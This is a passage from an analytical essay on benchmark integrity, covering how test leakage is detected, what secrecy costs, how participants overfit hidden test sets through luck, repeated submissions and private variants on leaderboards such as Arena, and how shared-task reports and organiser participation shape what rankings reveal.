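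In FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 problems with solutions and Epoch AI kept 20 entirely to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Leakage cannot explain why a model does better on problems its developer has never seen. The held-out problems are probably easier, and that difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI had.

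#### Tests that neither side can read

Confidential computing could in principle remove the need for promises. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer sends the encrypted model there, and the organisers send the encrypted questions. The processor then issues a signed statement identifying the code it is running. Each side checks that statement and releases its decryption key only if the code is what they agreed on. The program then runs the test and outputs only the score.

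Early pilots of this kind ran small models. A leading model needs many processors working together, and all of them and the connections between them would have to be secure. Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, because a hardware flaw could expose both the model and the test. The method suits questions with stored answers, because a short program can mark them. If a person has to judge whether a long reply was harmful, they have to read it, and the reply may reveal the question.

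### How to tell whether a test has leaked

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on leakage. Developers had been using GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, for years. Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty, and tested models on both. According to *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families, across nearly all model sizes. The leading models of the day showed little sign of such a drop.

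Those models are now obsolete and school arithmetic no longer challenges the best systems, so the 13% can't be used to judge current models. The method is still useful because a fresh parallel set measures how much a score is inflated, which is what people want to know, and needs no access to the training data. Its weak point is matching the difficulty of the two sets. If the new questions are slightly harder, an uncontaminated model will look contaminated, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath shows how much difficulty can vary within one test. Comparing several models on both sets helps, because a difference in difficulty should affect them all while contamination should affect only some.

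ARC Prize watches for leakage by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers may have trained on the public ones, so it treats a shrinking gap as a warning that the semi-private tasks have become exposed too. When it checks an outside submission to ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the score only if the two results are within 3 percentage points. The limit for ARC-AGI-1 is 10 points because its public tasks are easier. The comparison becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score, because a model that gets 98.5% on the semi-private tasks can do at most 1.5 points better on the public ones, whether or not anything has leaked.

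The other methods look for traces of the test itself. In an overlap search, a developer takes every run of, say, thirteen words from the test and looks for it in the training data. This reliably finds exact copies, but it misses a copied problem in which someone has changed the names and objects, and it raises false alarms when a question quotes a famous text. Only someone with the training data can do the search, so outsiders usually have to trust the developer's result.

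A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that organisers put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and exclude any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained it, though possibly only a web page about the test. If it can't, that proves very little, because people often copy the questions without the string.

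Membership tests rely on language models' tendency to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. A tester compares the probability of a test question with that of similar text that cannot have been in the training data. The results are often unreliable for large models, which may have been trained on a passage only once and also assign high probabilities to any plain, predictable sentence. A stricter version compares the probability of the test file in its published order with that of shuffled copies. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not favor the published order, so a clearly higher probability for that order is good evidence that the file was in the training data. But the tester needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide, and the method fails if the questions were in the training data in some other order.

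All of these methods are better at detecting contamination than at ruling it out. Cruz and Aji likewise say contamination is hard to detect after the fact, which is their reason for keeping questions sealed until developers have submitted their models.

### Contamination without a leak

A model's output can suggest that it has learned from benchmark data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in what the model learned.

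That does not mean Google had the hidden tasks. ARC Prize has published hundreds of similar puzzles, and many people have discussed them online. Chollet and colleagues argue that thorough practice on the public tasks is enough to raise a model's score on the hidden ones if the two sets are closely similar, because current models can adapt what they know to problems that differ somewhat from their training data. The researchers could not say how large the effect was, or whether Google had intended it.

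This is a problem for hiding data as an approach, because a secure server does not prevent it. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI competitions set the standard for rigorous evaluation of generative AI, favours a stricter rule that no test example may be too similar to any training example. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce when nobody outside the company knows the training examples. ARC Prize responded by changing the format to interactive games in its third version.

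Whether this kind of preparation counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A bank that wants software to read invoices should be pleased that a model has practised on thousands of them. ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system copes with something new, so this kind of practice undermines the result.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in questions they aren't allowed to see. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, the total rose to 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

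Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and developers had been reporting scores on them for well over a year. Only twelve of the problems are public. Apart from the people working with Epoch AI, only OpenAI, whose models were being tested, could check most of the stored solutions.

Faulty test problems can hide differences between models as well as lower their scores. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected the faulty problems in GSM8K to create GSM8K-Platinum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Cruz and Aji report that Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

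Suppose a scorer marks 40 answers wrong for each of two models, but some of those answers were good and the answer key was wrong. Correcting the key clears 38 of the first model's answers and 24 of the second's, leaving them with 2 and 16 real mistakes. The second model lost less to the faulty key because it gave the key's wrong answers more often, perhaps by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. A model that had memorised the key would benefit in the same way, so errors in a leaked test can reward contamination.

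Vendrow and colleagues could do this work because GSM8K was public. Outsiders need access to a test to correct it, but access does not ensure that anyone will check it. GSM8K had been available since 2021, and its errors remained through more than three years of heavy use.

Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored exactly 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Perhaps they all fail on the same one or two puzzles, either because those puzzles are unusually difficult or because the stored answers are wrong. Only ARC Prize can look at the puzzles and answers to find out.

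Organisers usually reply that they will release the test after using it. The questions stay secret while they matter for the ranking, and afterwards anyone can look for mistakes and reuse the data. Proposals for sealed exams, such as Cruz and Aji's, rely on this later release. It is a good answer for a single event, although corrections arrive after the organisers have announced the winner.

A recurring test needs new questions every time. Cioppa and colleagues suggest keeping data fully private at first, then releasing the questions without answers, and finally opening the data for training, but they point out that the private supply eventually runs out. New questions also make scores from different years harder to compare, because scores may rise only because the questions were easier. Organisers can measure the difference in difficulty by keeping some old questions hidden and reusing them,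 but those questions then go unchecked for longer.

Cioppa and colleagues would decide whether to release the test data based on the purpose of the test. Researchers who want to learn from each other's methods should release it, while a government agency choosing a supplier may reasonably keep its test secret permanently. They note that organisers can run both kinds of test side by side, and that ARC-AGI-2 already comes close to this. But some safety tests, such as a set of detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus, could be hazardous to publish at any time, so their organisers would have to find a few vetted outsiders to check the answers.

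## How can participants overfit a test set they never see?

A hidden test can give misleading results even if no question or answer leaks, because participants still see their scores. Choosing the system with the highest score favours lucky systems. Participants can also overfit adaptively, by using their scores to decide what to change in their systems.

### Selection by luck

Suppose a system can answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind, and the organisers test it on 1,000 of them. Its score will rarely be exactly 80%, because some samples contain more questions it can answer than others do. The typical size of this deviation, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

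Suppose a team submits 20 systems that each have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 1.26, or about 2.4 percentage points. The team's best system will therefore score about 82.4% on the test set but only about 80% on new questions. The same thing happens if 20 teams submit one system each and everyone looks only at the winner.

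The effect is smaller if the systems make the same mistakes, as versions of one model tend to do. A lucky sample of questions then raises all their scores together, and only the luck that differs between them can put one ahead. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, which reduces it to 1.2 points.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions of a model can need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The right number is hard to determine because correlation is easy to overestimate. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the score that decided the ranking. That score was the unweighted average of two tests, and the smaller test, with 9% of the questions, produced 91% of the random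 variation.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards. They drew random samples of the test tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimated was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

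Keeping the test private doesn't reduce this effect, because chance causes it. A longer test does reduce it, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

### A limit for submissions fixed in advance

Statisticians can put a limit on how wrong the scores are likely to be, provided that participants settle all their submissions before seeing any score. Let *n* be the number of test items and *k* the number of submissions. For a single submission, the chance that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that at least one of *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

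ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the *k* scores is within ε of the truth. For δ = 0.05, the limits in percentage points are:

| Submissions | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The limit for 20 submissions on 1,000 items is wider than the 2.4 points in the example above because it covers all 20 scores at once, whatever the systems' true accuracy, while the 2.4 points is an average. The limit grows slowly with the number of submissions because *k* appears inside a logarithm. Even a million submissions would only about double it.

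### Combining random guesses

The formula stops applying once somebody uses an earlier score to design a submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much worse overfitting can then get, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject or access to the questions.

Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 files of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets a score for each file. About half of the files score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps only those files. For each question, the final submission gives the answer that most of them give.

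The average kept file agrees with the answer key on only about 51.3% of the questions. But a majority vote among 500 files, each leaning slightly towards the right answers, is right about 71% of the time. The best single file out of the 1,000 would score about 55%, so most of the inflation comes from combining files. On new questions, the final submission would do no better than chance.

This attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. Making 100 times as many submissions therefore produces about ten times the error, until the score nears the maximum. If the submissions are fixed in advance, going from 10 to 1,000 raises the limit on the error only from 5.5 to 7.3 points on a test of 1,000 items.

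Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a competition platform. They used 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the live score. The attacker's live score soon rose far above chance, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Few real participants would submit random guesses, but a team does something similar when it tries many small changes and combines the ones that raised its score.

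### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a margin, for example 1 percentage point.
2. They score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than the margin, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. If it doesn't, they show the old best score again.

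If the published best is 80%, a participant whose submission scores 80.7% sees 80% again. A submission that scores 81.4% raises the published best to 81%, and a later one has to score more than 82% to raise it again. The attacker with the random files now learns almost nothing from most of them. Each new record also makes the next one less likely, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

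The paper bounds the gap between the published best score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this gap is very likely to stay below a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants choose their submissions. The proof uses the fact that the Ladder gives little feedback. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, so a short list of when it rose, and to what value, describes everything participants have learned from the feedback. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could have led to, so the argument for submissions fixed in advance can cover all of them.

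This guarantee describes how the error grows, but it is far too loose to serve as an error bar. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test items, the theorem's formula gives a 95% confidence bound on the error of about 22 points, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its error was no larger than expected from picking the best of the random files.

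For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically. A submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. When they ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed.

Limiting feedback may not hurt participants' results much either. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw a full score for each attempt, while others learned only whether it had improved on their best so far. The agents with less feedback did as well or slightly better on fresh data for all eight datasets.

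The Ladder has two known weaknesses. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also assumes a single ranking. If organisers report ten categories, a submission that is mediocre overall may be the best in one category, or under some weighting of several, so many more submissions produce new information.

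In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) tested this by attacking copies of four language model benchmarks. Their submissions sent each prompt to one of two models at random, and they combined the successful submissions by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the average score, the attacker finished first on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 49% of trials. That rose to 95% when the leaderboard also revealed the category scores of every submission that no earlier one had equalled or beaten in every category. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a shared task would normally accept, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to this kind of overfitting. Their results are still a reason for caution with safety tests that report scores for many categories.

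### Why rankings have survived reuse

If participants behaved like the attacker, popular machine learning benchmarks would have become useless long ago. Kaggle's competitions provide a way to check for overfitting. As Cioppa and colleagues explain, Kaggle divides its hidden test data into a public part, which produces the live scores, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) compared the rankings on the two parts in more than 100 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

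In the same year, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been reusing for years, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the most recent models should have lost much of their lead. It is more likely that accuracy fell because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones.

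Several compatible explanations have been proposed for why so little overfitting occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves. Mania, Hardt and colleagues argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that competing models make largely the same predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in the same year that having many possible labels makes overfitting harder. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, a random guess is almost never right, so its score reveals very little about the correct answers.

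Bertran and colleagues tested another idea, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test items. They had one AI agent develop a model using scores from a validation set, then compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A second agent, with no access to the validation set, tried to rebuild the model from this prompt. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The researchers then let agents see the validation data and told them to raise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data, and in all 38 the gain disappeared when the method was compressed. This is good evidence for the idea, at least for AI agents working on standard problems.

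Fregonara and colleagues asked what happens if researchers openly break the rule and tune their models on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, trying 30 settings at a time. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score led to the same settings as choosing by validation score in nearly half of the runs. Tuning on the test set inflated the test scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking barely changed as long as everybody tuned the same way. If only one team did this, it would gain an unfair advantage. Thirty settings is also a small search for a company with a large computing budget.

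This evidence supports trusting the broad order of systems more than their exact scores or small leads. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found that 391 of the leads were too small to distinguish from chance, even before allowing for selection. Much of the reassuring evidence also comes from image recognition, where each model gets one score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Hardt's more recent view that rankings were surprisingly stable in the ImageNet period but are much less stable on language model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can reorder the rest.

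Small tests deserve particular suspicion. Cioppa and colleagues report that by 2024 ARC Prize had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. Even if participants had fixed all those submissions in advance, the formula above would allow errors of up to 25 points. The formula therefore can't rule out overfitting, but it doesn't show that anyone overfitted the puzzles, which are much harder to guess than yes-or-no questions.

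### Baidu's extra accounts

ImageNet's organisers kept the test labels on a server and let each team submit twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, although the limit allowed about 48 in that time. Baidu had recently reported a record error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The organisers barred the team from submitting for a year, and Baidu apologised.

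The extra submissions probably helped Baidu less than one might assume from the scandal. The test set had 100,000 images, so the standard error of a score was about 0.07 points. If 200 systems were equally good and made independent errors, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it was, compared with 0.15 for the best of 48. Baidu's versions must have shared many of their errors, which would make the gain from luck smaller, so luck alone can't explain its lead of 0.24 points. The team could have gained more by using the scores to guide its work. Outsiders couldn't tell how much, and Google's team had followed the limit, so the ban was reasonable.

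### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can benefit from lucky scores even without a fixed test set. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests. The prompts are always new, so nobody can memorise them, but a developer can still enter several versions of a model and publish only the best.

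Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were doing this on a large scale. In a sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

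Their simulation drew scores for variants of a model from a distribution centred on 1,200 and recorded the highest. The paper's main text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but its summary gives about 100 points for 10. In a live experiment, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

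Arena replied that the simulation reflected an arbitrary choice of how widely to spread the scores. In its own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It denied favouring anyone, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

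Arena is right about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants should gain about 13 points by chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a higher range of 32 to 56 points, but that comes from resampling just 4,676 contests, and scores vary more by chance when there are fewer votes. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could also be due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points.

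The complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. A developer that can test 27 variants learns which one Arena's visitors prefer, and that variant may not be better at anything else. A rival that enters only one model has to guess what visitors will prefer. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

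Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many of these variants each developer could test at once, suggesting three. Arena did neither, but it did address the role of luck. Since 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that its developer first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until enough people have voted on it after its release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, but a developer that wants a score listed before general release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

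### What each safeguard prevents

A cap on submissions mainly stops participants from combining information from many scores. With ten submissions on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the attack with random guesses reaches only about 52%, no better than the best single submission. A cap does much less to limit the effect of luck. Cutting the number of equally good systems from 20 to 10 reduces the winner's expected advantage only from 2.4 points to 1.9. The cap also has to apply to whole organisations, as the Baidu case showed, and organisers can use registration to enforce this.

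Coarse scores hide the small differences that the attack relies on. Rounding has to be severe to stop the attack, since Blum and Hardt prove that it still works with steps of 1/√n, which is about 3 points on a test of 1,000 items. Kaggle's scores had five decimal places. The Ladder gives more protection for a given margin because it also reports no new score for a submission that isn't a clear improvement. Organisers of a shared task can go further by withholding all scores until the deadline, as CheckThat! did. Teams then have no scores to adapt to, so the limit for submissions fixed in advance applies however many they send.

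A single-use holdout set removes the advantage participants gained from earlier scores, because fitting a system to the regular test set doesn't help it on new items. If a team enters one system, its holdout score is right on average. But when organisers rank 20 teams on the holdout set and announce a winner, they are again selecting partly for luck, so the winning score is probably too high. They can correct for this by scoring the winner on another set of new items, or by publishing margins of error and declaring a tie when the lead is too small to be meaningful. The holdout set works only once, because its scores will influence what participants build for the next round.

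## Do participants' reports turn rankings into knowledge?

Even a reliable ranking shows only which system scored highest, not why. The winner may have had a better method, a stronger underlying language model or more computing power, and other researchers need to know which before they can build on the result. Donna Harman wrote in 1992 that the importance of TREC was "not to show any system to be superior" but to compare more techniques than one group could try. Webis, which quotes her, complains that many of today's shared tasks produce little more than a leaderboard.

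System description papers should explain why some systems scored higher than others. SemEval's *Paper Submission Requirements* asks participants for enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. It also asks for ablation experiments, in which a team removes one component, leaves the rest unchanged and scores the system again. If a system scores 80% with its search step and 79% without it, the search step added little to the score. Comparing different teams' systems gives less clear evidence about a component's effect, because the systems differ in many ways at once. Birzeit University's *Paper Submission Guidelines* tells teams to separate their official results from later ones, since a team that experiments after the answers are released can pick whatever scored best.

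An overview paper can also identify the test items that no system got right. *Results of the 1st Asynchronous CASTLE Challenge* (2026) reports on a question-answering contest at a workshop on egocentric vision (video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint). The best team answered 108 of 185 questions correctly, but at least one ranked team was right on 176 of them, leaving nine that none answered correctly. The organisers suggest that a combination of the systems might do better than any one of them. It might, but some of the 176 may have been lucky guesses. Random guessing scored 25%, and if five teams guess independently at that rate, at least one will be right 76% of the time. A combined system would also need a way to choose between the teams' answers.

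### A winner that tied with the baseline

The overview paper *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a ranking can leave out. The task tested systems on everyday knowledge in more than 30 combinations of language and region, with questions such as when people in a given place usually have dinner. Native speakers had supplied the answers. The team king001 won the short-answer track with a system that searched documents about each region and passed what it found to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as the organisers' baseline, which used the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

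The test also included older questions that had been public since 2024. On these, king001 scored between 93.6% and 100%. In Hausa it scored 94.2%, while GPT-4.1 scored 32.4%. The organisers therefore based their main results on the new questions and suggested that developers might have trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the old ones.

Their full results show that a second team, qinchihongye, matched king001 to the decimal on many of the old question sets, including Hausa and Assamese, although the two teams' scores differed on most of the new ones. The two systems may have been related, or both may have drawn on the same published answers, perhaps without the teams noticing that the documents their systems searched contained those answers. Memorization by a language model is a less likely explanation for such exact matches. But qinchihongye submitted no paper, so readers can't compare the two methods.

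In its paper, the team GUIR, which came third on short answers, reported that people marked its Farsi answers 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer had. The scorer looked for exact matches after simplifying word endings, which works badly in a language where words take many forms. Only 5.1 points separated first place from third, so errors of this size could change the order if they affected some systems more than others. GUIR had an interest in a higher mark, so somebody else should repeat the check. Another team, CultRAG, found that searching for background material helped with questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered scores for Britain and the United States.

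### What the reports leave out

Overview papers depend on what participants choose to report. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (2026), on answering financial questions, compares the components of ten systems in a table that leaves a cell blank when a team did not report a component, so readers can't tell whether the system lacked it or the team's paper didn't mention it. All the documented systems used structured prompts, so the comparison can't show whether structured prompts help. The organisers also had no baseline, and they acknowledged that their ranking could not establish how hard the task was or whether the small differences among the leaders were reliable.

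The gaps are larger in less formal reports. For *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, Xiao (2026) collected 517 descriptions of systems from Kaggle competitions and 76 papers from shared tasks. In 234 of the Kaggle descriptions, or 45%, he could not establish whether or how the team had further trained its model. The collection was still informative. Among systems that generated text with a large language model, 17 of 20 from shared tasks had a component that scored, ranked or selected candidates, compared with 18 of 55 from Kaggle. A reader who knows only that a team used a language model therefore knows little about how its system works. The difference between the two groups may partly reflect fuller reporting in the papers.

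From April to June 2017, Parra Escartín and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits. They analysed 167 of the 175 responses, excluding eight from people who did not know what a shared task was. Among those who answered each question, 70% tended to report positive results rather than negative ones, and 66% tended to tune their systems to the metric rather than to real use. Some 81% thought that well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage, and 64% saw a lack of replicability, meaning that others could not reproduce the results.

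These percentages can't be generalized to the whole field. The survey spread through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Most questions offered four choices with labels only at the two ends, and the question on replicability asked only whether it was lacking in "some shared tasks", which is easy to agree with. The first two answers deserve more weight than the others because respondents were admitting to their own practices. Several defended tuning to the metric by saying they had entered to win. One reason for not reporting failures was that negative results are harder to publish.

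### Organisers who compete

Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, checked some of these worries against the records of about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016. To compare results from contests of different sizes, they used a normalised rank:

(rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1).

First place gives 0 and last place gives 1. Fifth place among nine teams gives 0.5. If the order is random, the average is also 0.5 for any number of teams.

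Teams with no company members averaged 0.52, and teams made up entirely of company staff averaged 0.23. Teams that included the task's own organisers averaged 0.08, which is roughly second place in a contest with 12 teams. Nissim and colleagues write that organisers took part in 5.8% of the tasks, but this seems to be a share of teams, since their table lists 56 organiser teams among 966.

The researchers suggest that organisers did well because they mostly entered small contests, with 3.5 teams on average. The number of teams alone can't explain this, because the measure already adjusts for it, but small contests may attract weaker opponents. The formula is undefined when only one team enters, and if the researchers counted such cases as 0, the average would look better than it should.

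Expertise surely explains part of the result. People organise tasks on problems they have studied for years, and for some languages they may be among the few specialists available. The company teams also show that a group can finish near the top without organising the task. But organisers see the data earlier, know how the annotators settled doubtful cases and may have watched the test set being built. They can also decide not to enter a system they know is weak. The averages don't show how much each of these causes contributes. A better comparison would set teams' results on tasks they organised against the same teams' results on similar tasks they only entered.

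In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 60% of respondents leaned towards letting organisers compete in their own tasks. Nissim and colleagues would allow it if both the overview and the system paper disclose it, which had not always happened in their sample. Disclosure is probably enough when the purpose is to learn about methods, but when a buyer or regulator will rely on the ranking, organisers should score their own system as a baseline and leave it unranked.

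### Teams that disappear

About 9% of the teams that Nissim and colleagues counted published no description of their system. Of the all-company teams, 97% wrote a paper, compared with 90% of teams without company members. But some respondents to the survey found papers from industry and government more opaque, so even groups that usually submit papers may disclose little in them.

More recent tasks vary widely in how many participants produce papers. In *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), on translating Arabic dialects, 12 of the 13 teams wrote papers. *StanceEval 2026* (2026) had 30 teams and 20 accepted papers, after its organisers excluded entries that had labelled the test set by hand or probed for the answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues received 62 final submissions but only 19 papers.

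Nobody knows how many teams leave because they did badly. As Nissim and colleagues point out, a team that withdraws doesn't appear in the reports. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, expected researchers to fear for their funding and companies for their products. Respondents to the later survey gave more ordinary reasons for pulling out: too much work, poor documentation, or a system that wasn't ready. But only five respondents had pulled out, and people may prefer not to mention embarrassment.

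Some organisers rank only the teams that write a paper. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) drew more than 1,000 participants and gives results for 67 teams, and *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) follows the same rule. This encourages good teams to write papers, but it also lets a team with a poor score stay out of the ranking by not writing one. The published results will then look better than the full set of attempts, much as they do when a developer tests private variants and publishes one. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025) handled this better by officially ranking only the 27 systems with papers but keeping an unofficial ranking of all submissions on its website.

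### How organisers can get better reports

Parra Escartín and colleagues turned their survey into a checklist for organisers. Its questions include whether organisers and annotators may compete, whether teams must submit a paper and release their code, and whether low-ranked teams may stay anonymous. Organisers choose their own answers, so the checklist's main benefit is that participants learn the rules before they start.

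IslamicEval 2025, a shared task on false statements by language models about Islamic texts, required a paper from every team that registered and requested the data. Teams that dropped out risked a ban from future events. Thirteen teams took part in the final phase (Mubarak, 2025). SemEval as a whole only encourages papers. Requiring them should produce a fuller record, but it may deter newcomers, and it can't make a reluctant team write a useful paper.

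Page limits restrict participants' reports less than they used to. Respondents in 2017 complained about four-page limits, but SemEval now allows five pages for a system entered in one task and does not count appendices, where teams can put the settings needed for replication.

Submitting code provides a check on what teams write. Nissim and colleagues note that running systems on a platform such as TIRA makes results easier to reproduce but doesn't give other researchers the software. They propose a main public track, in which teams may use only what others can then obtain freely, and a proprietary track for everyone else. ArgMining, a task on the arguments in United Nations resolutions, goes further, allowing only models with downloadable weights and at most 8 billion parameters. Others can rerun such systems but can learn little from the results about the strongest commercial models.

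Teams should get some reward for reporting negative results. SemEval gives its best-paper award for analysis and clear description, whatever the system's score, and in its 2021 *Paper Submission Instructions* it promised to accept any paper with clear and adequate details. Nissim and colleagues suggest a form with a separate space for what did not work. The E2E language generation challenge let teams in the lower half withdraw or anonymize their results. Anonymity is better because it protects a team's reputation and keeps the failed method on record.

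### When AI writes the reports

AI agents can now do some of this work. *Agent in the Loop*, the Webis task on writing overview papers, is proposed for the 2027 International Conference on Natural Language Generation (INLG) as part of the UniAgent series, which still lists its dates as tentative. Agents would summarise each team's approach in common terms, build a table comparing the approaches and appraise the results. Volunteer organisers would judge the output against their own overviews and the participants' work. Webis treats the human overview as a reference rather than the only right answer, since two good overviews may emphasise different things.

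An agent that reads only the papers will repeat their omissions. Webis also plans to supply code and the systems' outputs during the test, which would let an agent check a claim rather than rephrase it. UniAgent's organisers planned to run every system submitted to their 2026 event with several language models. This ablation would help separate the contribution of a team's method from that of the model it chose.

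Agents could also improve participants' reports, since a team without time for twenty ablations can let an agent run them. Webis worries that entries will become too alike if everybody relies on the same AI. Researchers learn less from a shared task with 40 teams if they all try the same idea. Entries to the everyday-knowledge task were already somewhat alike, as most teams combined standard prompting methods with one of several well-known language models.

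### What the developer of a closed model would have to report

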